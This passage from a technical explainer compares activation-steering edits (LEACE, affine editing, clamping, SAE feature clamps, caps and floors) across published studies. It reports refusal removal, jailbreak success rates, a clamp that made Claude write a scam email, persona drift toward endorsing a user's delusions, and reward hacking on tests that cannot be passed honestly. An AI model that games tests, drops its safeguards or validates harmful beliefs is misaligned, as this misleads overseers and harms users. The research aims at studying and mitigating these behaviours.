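Plain removal uses v both to measure the component and to subtract it. LEACE also subtracts along v, so r doesn't change, but it measures the component with w. It moves each activation along v, usually at a slant, onto a flat surface perpendicular to w. This makes the edit an *oblique* projection, whereas plain removal is *orthogonal*.

The slant helps because r often contains information about p. The two classes have the same average r, since their averages differ only along v. A linear prediction of p from r therefore adds no information that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. LEACE sets p to the best such prediction, which is closer on average to the original p than any constant would be.

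Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points, written here as (r, p), where p is r + 1 if the concept is present and r − 1 if it is absent.

| Point | Concept | Plain removal | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | absent | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | absent | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

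In both edited columns, the points with the concept are identical to the points without it. LEACE achieves this with half the squared change of the other edit because it keeps the part of p that can be predicted from r.

If r doesn't help predict p, the best prediction of p is its average, p̄, and LEACE replaces p with p̄. If that average is also zero, LEACE is the same as plain removal. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *MidSteer*, showing that plain removal is the smallest affine edit that erases the concept when activations have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations, conditions that real activations rarely meet.

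Even the smallest edit that removes a concept may damage information needed for another task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) chooses a different matrix, one that preserves the covariance between the activations and that task's labels while still preventing linear classifiers from detecting the concept.

### What erasure costs

Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an older language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information. After an edit that large, any change in the model's predictions might come from losing the other dimensions rather than the concept.

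They then erased parts of speech at every layer of several larger models. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next. The table shows how poorly each model then predicted text, in bits per byte, where higher is worse:

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace of the same size removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
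| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Orthogonal removal | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing part-of-speech information damaged predictions, while removing a random subspace barely affected them, so these models depend heavily on parts of speech. Orthogonal removal hides the same information from linear classifiers as LEACE does, but it did much more damage, making the models' predictions worse than guesses based on token frequencies. The two edits differ both in how they treat correlations and in whether they preserve the average activation, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

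Gaintseva and colleagues found a similar gap when they subtracted five times the component from Llama 2 7B Chat's activations to turn toxic text into helpful text. With the plain version, the score for how well replies kept to unrelated topics fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, and toxicity did not improve. A version based on LEACE kept the score at 8.47 and reduced toxicity slightly.

Oblique projections can lengthen activations, which orthogonal projections never do. In early experiments, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE made activations grow without limit at certain layers of some models, and the computation failed. They fixed this by blending the oblique and orthogonal projection matrices, which works because any blend still sends the difference of means to zero.

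*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that some lengthening is unavoidable if an edit is to delete one direction and leave an overlapping one intact. If the dot product of the two unit directions is ρ, orthogonal removal leaves only 1 − ρ² of the second direction's squared length. An oblique edit can keep all of it, but must then stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²):

| Overlap ρ | Squared length left by orthogonal removal | Minimum stretch for an oblique edit |
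|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.1 |

### Erasing a concept does not make a model avoid it

Erasure makes sense when a model should ignore something. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies should not rely on gender. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between men and women in how often such a classifier identified their profession correctly. When the classifier used activations from GPT-2, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.168 to 0.093, and accuracy fell only from 67.6% to 67.0%. The gap shrank much less for BERT (0.155 to 0.137) and Llama 2 7B (0.143 to 0.133).

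Toxicity is different because the goal is for the model to avoid it, which may require recognising it. Singh and colleagues argue that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from other text could produce toxic text more often.

In the worked example, let v stand for toxicity, with averages of 4 for ordinary text and 8 for toxic text, and equal amounts of each. LEACE preserves the overall average, so both groups end up with an average of 6. This lowers toxic text by 2 but also raises ordinary text by 2. If most real prompts are ordinary, the model may become more toxic overall. Plain removal would set everything to 0, which looks safer only because 0 happens to be on the non-toxic side in this example.

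Singh and colleagues instead shift only the activations closer to the toxic mean, moving them towards the non-toxic mean by the difference between the two. In GPT-2 Large, this reduced the toxicity measure from 25% to 16%, or to 9% when the edit also matched the groups' covariances. They did not include erasure in that comparison, so their warning about it is plausible but not an experimental result.

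### Restoring the reference point

Marshall and colleagues keep the removal step but correct where it leaves the activation. Their method, *affine concept editing*, uses the average activation without the behaviour, m⁻, and the average with it, m⁺. It has three steps:

1. Remove the component along v, which sets the projection to 0.
2. Add back p₀v, where p₀ = v·m⁻ is the projection of the average without the behaviour.
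3. Add α(m⁺ − m⁻), a chosen multiple of the difference of means.

Together these give

h' = h − pv + p₀v + α(m⁺ − m⁻).

In the worked example, p₀ is 4 and the difference of means is 4v, so the final projection is 4 + 4α. Setting α to 0 gives every activation the average projection for examples without the behaviour, and setting it to 1 gives the average for examples with it. Marshall and colleagues derive the formula from these two requirements, which determine the reference point and the length of the vector to add.

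| Edit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 5 | 9 |
| Addition of the difference of means | −1 | 9 | 13 |
| Plain removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain removal, then addition of the difference of means | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Arditi and co-authors had already removed the refusal component and then added the difference of means, and found that refusal came back. In this example, however, the same sequence raises activations only to 4, the level of an ordinary example *without* the concept. Without step 2, the result depends on how far the reference point is from zero.

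### Tests of the affine edit

Marshall and colleagues wanted α to determine the model's behaviour regardless of the prompt, a property they call standardisation. With perfect standardisation, a model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate for each value of α. They tested this on refusal in ten open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusal rates were much closer together under the affine edit than under addition. They were closest when α was somewhat outside the range from 0 to 1, so the group averages were not quite the right endpoints. The affine edit also standardised refusal better than addition in the other models, although in some of them no method fully controlled it. However, someone who only wants to make a behaviour more or less likely, rather than standardise it, may prefer addition because the prompt still influences the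 response.

The clearest evidence for the reference point comes from a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. A recurrent model carries a running state from one token to the next instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention. Plain removal made this model produce strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit with α = 0 produced coherent text. The two edits differ only in the added term p₀v. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that plain removal was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. This evidence comes from a single model, but the explanation does not depend on the model being recurrent, so a transformer whose projections were equally far from zero would probably fail in the same way.

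Because the affine edit did not control refusal perfectly, Marshall and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments with more thorough erasure methods, including LEACE. These did not improve standardisation and in many cases made the results worse, which is notable because Nora Belrose worked on both this paper and the LEACE paper. The team gives no figures and is unsure of the cause, but suggests that the steering vectors may be flawed or that linear methods may be unable to erase refusal fully.

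Another possible reason is that the methods serve different purposes. LEACE makes the smallest change that hides the concept, so the projection can vary with r. The affine edit gives every activation the same projection, which is closer to what standardisation requires.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) later compared plain removal and the affine edit with three addition methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The two removal methods had the strongest effects on refusal and bias. In the two larger models, both methods changed refusal by more than half the maximum possible amount. Results for hallucination were inconclusive, and every method also changed behaviours it was not meant to affect.

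Plain removal therefore worked well in these three models, but this is only weak evidence about how much the correction helps. Siu and colleagues applied plain removal throughout the network and the affine edit at only one layer, so the methods differed in more than the reference point. In their main results, they also discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, which would probably have excluded a failure like the one in the recurrent model.

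## Setting a component to a fixed value

Clamping gives every activation the same projection c, whatever the projection was before:

h' = h + (c − p)v.

Setting c to 0 gives h' = h − pv, so projection removal is a clamp at zero. The affine edit of Marshall and colleagues is also a clamp, and α sets the value of c.

Clamping the worked example to 8, the average for examples with the concept, has these effects:

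| Activation | Projection | Shift along v | Length | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 → 8 | +13 | 13 → 14.4 | 113° → 56° |
| B | 5 → 8 | +3 | 13 → 14.4 | 67° → 56° |
| C | 9 → 8 | −1 | 15 → 14.4 | 53° → 56° |

All three activations now have a typical amount of the concept, which addition achieved only for B. But C has lost some of the concept, even though the aim was to add it. A floor, which only raises projections, would have left C unchanged. A has moved by 13, which is more than the length of its remainder. Clamping makes its largest edits to the activations furthest from the target, and these may be the ones where the concept fits the prompt least.

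Like removal, clamping erases the differences between projections, so if A, B and C came from three prompts, the projection onto v no longer shows which prompt involved the concept most. The same applies to tokens within one prompt. The clamp holds only at the layer where it is applied, because later layers can move the projection away from c.

### What clamping assumes

Clamping gives complete control if the behaviour depends only on the projection. The model would then show the behaviour equally often on any two prompts clamped to the same c. If the behaviour also depends on r, the model can still behave differently on two prompts with equal projections, and a value of c that works for one may not work for the other.

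One way to check this is to apply several operators along the same direction and compare the results. If only the projection matters, the projections each operator produces should predict its effect.

### Three operators on one direction

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues made this comparison for tool calling, which is easy to count because a model either calls a tool or answers directly. The models had a search tool, a calculator and a Python interpreter, and their instructions allowed but did not require tool use.

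To find the direction, the team scored a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to open its reply with a tool call. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for the top and bottom tenths of the questions, measured at the last prompt token.

Adding twice this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its call rate from 0.07 to 0.82, and subtracting twice the vector lowered the rate to zero. In the four other models, adding twice the vector raised the call rate to 1.00. When Qwen3-4B could run real searches, the extra calls raised its accuracy on obscure factual questions from 0.29 to 0.56, with about 1.1 searches per question. When three times the vector was added, some of Qwen3-4B's calls were malformed.

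For clamping, the team measured c in standard deviations from the usual projection:

c = μ + tσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections at the last prompt token without steering. They tested two models on 150 mixed questions, one that rarely calls tools (Qwen3-4B) and one that calls them too often (Gemma-4-E4B):

| Edit | Call rate, Qwen3-4B | Call rate, Gemma-4-E4B |
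|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Clamp at −2σ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Clamp at −1σ | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Clamp at the mean | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Clamp at +1σ | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Clamp at +2σ | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Clamp at +3σ | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Removal (c = 0) | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Higher clamp values led to more calls in both models. Gemma went from almost no calls to a call for every question, but Qwen3-4B's call rate never rose above 0.16.

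Removing the component sets its projection to zero, which was 2.1 standard deviations above the usual projection in Qwen3-4B and 1.3 above it in Gemma. Removal had about the effect expected from clamps at those values. Removing the component to stop Gemma from calling tools would instead have raised its call rate from 0.37 to 0.90. Suppressing the calls required a projection well below zero.

### Why did clamping do so little in Qwen3-4B?

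Chen and colleagues suggest that clamping had little effect because it removes the differences in projection between questions, which addition keeps. If the chance of a tool call depends on the projection together with other information about the question, fixing the projection may have only a limited effect on a model that rarely calls tools.

They did not test this explanation, and the size of the edits suggests a simpler one. Addition and clamping both leave r unchanged, so at the edited layer they differ only in the projections they produce. Adding twice the vector raises the average projection by twice the gap between the top and bottom groups, while the highest clamp was 3 standard deviations above the mean. If that gap is more than 1.5 standard deviations, as seems likely for groups from opposite ends of a ranking, addition pushed the average question beyond every clamp in the table.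 Clamping Qwen3-4B at higher values, or adding just enough of the vector to bring the average to +3σ, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Clamping every projection in Gemma to the model's own mean unexpectedly raised the call rate from 0.37 to 0.61. The team explains that the clamp replaces a range of projections with a single value, which can change the average rate because the rate doesn't rise linearly with the projection. This probably accounts for only part of the increase. If we average Gemma's clamp results over a bell-shaped spread of projections, we get a call rate of about 0.55, which is still far above 0.37.

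One possible reason is that the clamp acted on every token, while μ and σ came only from the last token of each prompt. A projection that is normal for the last token may be unusual for the others. Clamping only the last prompt token would test this.

The last experiment measured which questions led Gemma to search. With only the search tool available, Gemma searched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of questions about popular ones, which makes sense because it is more likely to know the popular subjects already. After removal, the rates were 99% and 97%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal separating known from unknown questions lies along v. They may be right, but removal pushed both rates so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap. A clamp that kept the overall search rate near its usual level would have been a better test.

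### Clamping a feature of a sparse autoencoder

One can also clamp a feature that an SAE has learned. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a value for each feature i,

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ),

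where the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ come from training, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature vectors:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, scaled to length 1, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the feature values. The penalty keeps most of these values at zero. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

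To clamp feature j to a value c, one does the following:

1. Encode h to get all the feature values.
2. Replace fⱼ with c.
3. Decode the edited values.
4. Add back the *reconstruction error*, h − ĥ, which is the part of the original activation that the SAE failed to rebuild.

The fourth step matters because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Those of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Without the fourth step, every token would lose the unexplained part of its activation, even if the clamp matched the feature's existing value.

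With the fourth step, nearly everything cancels:

h' = ĥ + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ + (h − ĥ) = h + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ.

This is the clamping formula with fⱼ in place of the projection. The other features keep the values that the encoder gave them.

However, fⱼ generally differs from the projection of h onto dⱼ, because the encoder computes the feature with its own weights wⱼ and sets low values to zero. The edit, though, moves the activation along dⱼ. Suppose two activations have projections of 5 and 9 on dⱼ, and the encoder gives them feature values of 0 and 3. Clamping the *projection* to 8 would set both projections to 8, but clamping the *feature* to 8 adds 8 to the first and 5 to the second, giving 13 and 14. Clamping a feature therefore doesn't give every activation the same projection. It also leaves unchanged any trace of the concept in the reconstruction error or in other features.

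### Clamping a feature or adding its vector?

A simpler option is to add the decoder vector:

h' = h + cdⱼ.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses this version, with a strength of 5 for every feature, and applies it only while the model is generating text. Unlike addition, clamping needs the encoder while the model runs, because it uses the value of fⱼ at every token.

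The two edits differ by fⱼdⱼ. If the feature is inactive, fⱼ is zero and the edits are identical. Only a few hundred features out of millions are active on a typical token, so for most features the edits are identical on most tokens.

When the feature is already active, clamping gives a smaller push than addition, which can prevent overshooting. For example, a model steered towards a bridge soon writes about the bridge, and that text activates the feature by itself. Addition still applies its full push, while clamping adds only the difference between the feature's current value and the target.

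The size of c determines how much this matters. Let m be the highest value of the feature in ordinary text. For a token where the feature is already at m, the two operators give these shifts along dⱼ:

| Strength c | Shift from clamping | Shift from addition |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | m |
| 2m | m | 2m |
| 5m | 4m | 5m |
| 10m | 9m | 10m |

The choice of operator can determine whether there is any edit at all when the value is within the feature's normal range, but it changes the edit by at most a tenth when the value is 10 times the feature's maximum.

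### Anthropic's demonstrations

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token and gave each clamp as a multiple of the feature's maximum value in the SAE's training data. Some of the results were striking:

| Feature | Clamp | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3× | Produced an error message for correct code |
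| Errors in code | −5× | Gave the output that faulty code would have had without the bug |
| Functions that add | 5× | Gave 3 as the result of multiplying 1 by 2 |
| Unsafe code | 5× | Wrote code that overran its allotted memory |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write |
| AI assistants | −2× | Described itself as a person |

These cases are good evidence that the features influence behaviour. For example, one feature normally activates on code that performs addition, and clamping it made the model treat a multiplication as an addition. But these cases are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often such a clamp works.

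Interesting results usually required values outside the feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features would normally be active together. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat a single token indefinitely.

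Negative clamps are unusual because the encoder never produces a negative value. Clamping a feature to −5 times its maximum m adds a negative multiple of dⱼ, which takes the activation past the point where the feature is absent. If the feature is at its maximum, a clamp at zero shifts the activation by −m along dⱼ, and a clamp at −5m shifts it by −6m. Neither of the two negative clamps in the table has a matching clamp at zero, so we can't tell whether switching the feature off would have been enough.

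Anthropic also let the public try one of these edits. *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the company turned up the bridge feature and Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name. The feature corresponds to the bridge at very high values, but the median text that activates it is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's automated scoring. Clamping to 10 times the maximum shows what the feature does at a level it never reaches naturally, which may differ from what it does at ordinary levels. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features become less specific at low values, but argue that the largest values have the most influence on behaviour. For steering, the objection matters most when someone chooses a low clamp and expects a weaker version of the same effect.

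Templeton and colleagues also compared clamping a feature with adding a difference-of-means vector. They took seven cases in which clamping had worked and built a vector for each from the one or two examples they had used to find the feature. Adding the vector worked about as well in two cases and failed in five, including secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code. The comparison favours clamping, because the SAE learned its features from a huge amount of text and each vector came from a handful of examples at most. They acknowledge this and expect that vectors built from more data could do as well or better.

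### Anthropic's evaluation of feature steering

Five months later, Anthropic tested feature steering more systematically. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. It describes the edit as adding a constant along the feature, but refers readers for details to the earlier paper, which describes clamping. The difference matters at a strength of 0, where addition leaves the model unchanged but clamping switches the feature off.

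Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU or on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, which Anthropic calls the "sweet spot". Anthropic was surprised to find the same range for all 29 features.

Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, give an example of what happens outside it. They asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while they steered a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model offered completions with both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and commented on the history of nursing. At 12, it ignored the request and talked about men in elementary teaching.

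Within the sweet spot, many features had the expected effect. Raising the strength of an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. Setting a feature for multiple perspectives to 5 reduced the overall score on a test of social bias by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%.

Other effects were harder to predict:

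- The feature for awareness of gender bias *increased* gender bias by 10%, and it increased age bias by even more, 13%.
- The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that researchers pick features by the text that activates them, and that text may not show how the features affect the output. The company concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

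Prompting also had side effects. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to hold various views on abortion, it chose anti-abortion answers from about 13% to 83% of the time, depending on the prompt. With the same prompts, it chose *anti-immigration* answers from 16% to 51% of the time. Some of steering's side effects may therefore come from links between political views that the model learned from its training data, rather than from the operator.

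The evaluation used multiple-choice questions and only ten samples per question, which made the results noisy. The edit also applied to the user's question as well as the reply, so it may have changed how the model read the question. Anthropic did not compare addition with other operators. It suggested multiplying active features, removing features, and making edits that depend on whether another feature is active, because addition may create internal states that the model would never produce on its own.

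### Choosing the value

More recent studies express clamp values in different units, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the SAE's own units. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses a feature's average value on examples where the model had correctly detected a hazard as its unit.

| Study | Unit | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Feature's maximum | −10 to 10, typically |
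| Jørgensen and Hansen | SAE's own units | 100 to 575 |
| *Interpretability without actionability* | Feature's average on correctly detected hazards | 1 or 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Standard deviations from the mean projection | −2 to 3 |

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that each feature needs its own value. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, they tried values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 for each feature, and had a judge model rate the replies for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. They used some of the replies to choose the best value for each feature and the rest to measure performance.

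The resulting scores on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, were close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still below those of prompting. Earlier work on the same benchmark had found SAEs much weaker, but it had used a single value for all features. Tuning the clamp probably helped, but we can't tell how much, because Jørgensen and Hansen also changed how they chose the features. They matched features to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the features likely to affect the model's output.

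"Interpretability without actionability", by contrast, stayed close to natural values. It clamped a set of hazard-related features to one or two times their average on correctly detected hazards, so that missed hazards would look like detected ones inside the model. It concludes overall that mechanistic methods like this one could not correct the model's errors. This fits Templeton and colleagues' experience that clamps within the normal range rarely do much, but it doesn't show that a higher value would have worked.

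Higher values are also more likely to cause damage, so the clamp needs tuning against unrelated tasks as well as the target behaviour. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that clamping features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning and made it refuse harmless requests more often.

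## Caps, floors and conditional edits

A clamp moves every activation to the same projection, including activations that needed no change. Caps, floors and gates leave some activations alone.

A *cap* lowers a projection to a threshold t, but only if it is above t:

h' = h − max(0, p − t)v.

A *floor* does the reverse, raising any projection below t:

h' = h + max(0, t − p)v.

A floor at t along v is the same edit as a cap at −t along −v, so the name depends only on the sign chosen for v.

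The *piece-wise rule* from 2023 edits every activation, pushing it further to whichever side of zero it is already on:

h' = h + sign(v·h)v.

Here sign(v·h) is 1 for a positive projection and −1 for a negative one. Multiplying the last term by s gives a push of strength s.

A *gate* applies an edit only when a detector fires. With addition as the edit, the formula is

h' = h + g(h)sv,

where g(h) is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it does not. The detector can be a threshold on p, but it can also use a different direction or a different layer, or look only at the prompt.

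### The worked example with a threshold of 6

A threshold of 6 is halfway between the average projections without the concept (4) and with it (8).

| Activation | No edit | Cap at 6 | Floor at 6 | Signed push of 4 | Subtract 4 if p > 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −5 | 6 | −9 | −5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 5 |

The cap changes only C, and the floor changes only A and B. Neither edit has a jump at the threshold, because an activation just past it moves only slightly. A cap becomes an ordinary clamp if the threshold t is below every projection, since it then moves them all to t. A floor does the same if t is above every projection.

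The signed push jumps at zero, so a projection of 0.1 becomes 4.1 while −0.1 becomes −4.1. It also pushes B from 5 to 9 because 5 is positive, even though 5 is close to the average without the concept. Using the sign of p − 6 instead would move the dividing line from zero to 6, sending B to 1 and C to 13.

The gated subtraction is also discontinuous at its threshold. A projection of 5.9 is unchanged, while one of 6.1 drops to 2.1, so the activation that had more of the concept ends up with much less. A cap never reverses the order of two projections, but it makes all projections above the threshold equal.

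The paper that proposed the piece-wise rule tested it on the chat model Vicuna-13B, using a direction for the harmfulness of an instruction. The rule was meant to make harmful instructions register as more harmful and harmless ones as less harmful. Matching the sign in this way improved slightly on constant addition. Under a handwritten jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, the model refused 65% of harmful instructions without steering, 78% with constant addition and 84% with the piece-wise rule. It still followed 95% of harmless instructions with addition and 96% with the rule. Under an automatically generated jailbreak, it refused 81% of harmful instructions with addition and 83% with the rule, and followed 92% of harmless instructions with either.

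### What a threshold has to get right

Caps, floors and gates rely on a threshold to separate the activations that need changing from those that don't, including on new inputs. The operator can edit an activation that was fine (a false alarm) or leave one that needed changing (a miss).

The effect of a false alarm depends on the operator. When an ordinary activation is slightly above the threshold, a cap lowers it slightly, but a gate applies the full edit, which may make the model refuse a harmless question. A miss has the same effect with either operator, since the model behaves as if it had not been steered. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

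One can set a threshold at a percentile of the projections on a reference dataset, or try a range of values and keep the one that gives the best results on held-out examples. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a floor on the cosine between an activation and a direction for coherent English. It sets the floor halfway between the tails of two distributions of cosines, one from when the model describes a concept in coherent English and one from when it enacts the concept. All of these methods rely on examples collected in advance, so a threshold can fail when the inputs differ from those examples.

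### A floor along the Assistant Axis

Chat models have a default character, the helpful Assistant, which they can slip out of. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to that character. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, such as a jester or a ghost, and a judge model rated how fully each reply took on the role. At every layer, they averaged each role's activations over the replies that fully took on the role. They subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for ordinary Assistant replies to get a vector pointing towards the Assistant, which they called the Assistant Axis.

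Long conversations can move a model along this axis without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI made them drift away. The models were more likely to answer harmful questions after drifting.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection along the axis. They call the method *activation capping*, but in the terms used here it is a floor. They collected the projections of 912,000 replies, both in and out of the Assistant character, and compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability, and was close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies. That average is higher than the role-play average by construction, so the paper presumably counts percentiles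 from the Assistant end. A floor at the average also slightly raises many ordinary activations, not just those in replies that have gone wrong.

Getting a useful effect required editing several layers. The best settings edited 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These layers were in the later part of each network, and the edits applied at every token.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to go along with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. The floor reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. If that relative reduction applied evenly across this range, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work.

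The floor caused no overall loss on four capability tests:

| Test | What it measures | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Some settings raised scores slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these tests, so the figures for the setting they chose may be slightly optimistic.

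They also replayed conversations that had gone badly, using the same user messages but with the floor switched on. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions about AI that they were not losing touch with reality. With the floor, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With the floor, its reply identified signs of serious distress. These are individual cases with simulated users, and none of the models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

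### The same threshold in other languages

Lu and colleagues set their threshold on English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked whether that threshold carried over to 30 other languages in Qwen3-32B. They measured the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies in each language onto the English axis, at the layers where the floor applies.

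English was the only language whose average was above the threshold. In the other 30, the floor would raise the value for a typical ordinary reply, generally by more in languages with less text on the web. So a change of language can trigger the edit even when the model's character hasn't changed.

The direction also varies by language. Yoo and colleagues built a separate Assistant Axis for each language, and the cosines between these and the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two independent English versions had a cosine of 0.97 with each other.

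Yoo and colleagues did not apply the floor in these languages, so its effect on replies is unknown. It might not be harmful, since when they used addition to push the model towards the Assistant in nine languages, the share of jailbreak prompts that got useful harmful help fell from 51% to 23%. But a floor is attractive mainly because it leaves normal replies alone, and this one wouldn't do that outside English. They suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language.

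### Caps, floors and addition against reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task by a trick its designers did not intend, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026) compares addition, caps and floors as ways to reduce reward hacking.

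Qwen3.5-27B acted as a coding agent on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with corrupted tests that no honest solution can pass. The right response is to submit code that follows the specification, even though it will fail the tests. The model's performance on the original problems, which have correct tests, showed whether steering damaged its ability to code.

To find a direction, the team had a judge model label sentences in the agent's reasoning as planning a hack or declining to hack. For each kind of sentence, they subtracted the average activation over the rest of the same run from the activation on those sentences. They scaled the two resulting vectors to equal length and subtracted the declining vector from the planning vector, so a higher projection means more hacking. They applied every edit at one layer, to all the reasoning tokens.

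The highest projection within a stretch of reasoning predicted a coming hack better than the average projection did, which suggests that hacks follow brief spikes. That was a good reason to try a cap, which lowers only the projections above a threshold, whereas addition shifts all of them.

The test covered 30 problems with two runs each:

| Edit | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original problem |
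|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Addition of −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Addition of −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Addition of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Addition of −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |

(The first two columns don't add up to 100% because some runs neither hacked nor submitted an honest solution.)

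Lowering the cap edits more tokens and moves them further, and hacking fell from 10% to zero as the cap went down. Lower caps should also reduce ability, but the table shows no clear loss. With only 60 runs behind each rate, the 90% confidence interval for the unsteered solve rate is 65% to 83%, which includes every solve rate in the table.

The table also shows no winner between capping and addition, since even the smallest addition matched the cap at −8. The argument for the cap is that it changes the activations less. Meek and colleagues measured each shift relative to how much activations naturally vary in that direction, then averaged over all tokens, counting untouched tokens as zero. By this measure, they report, the dynamic edits disturb activations less than uniform addition. Smaller changes may make side effects less likely in untested situations, but they brought no measurable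 benefit in this experiment.

Floors did worse. For these, the team built a different direction from reasoning that cited written rules against reward hacking. They wanted to add something that would otherwise be missing.

| Edit along the rules direction | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
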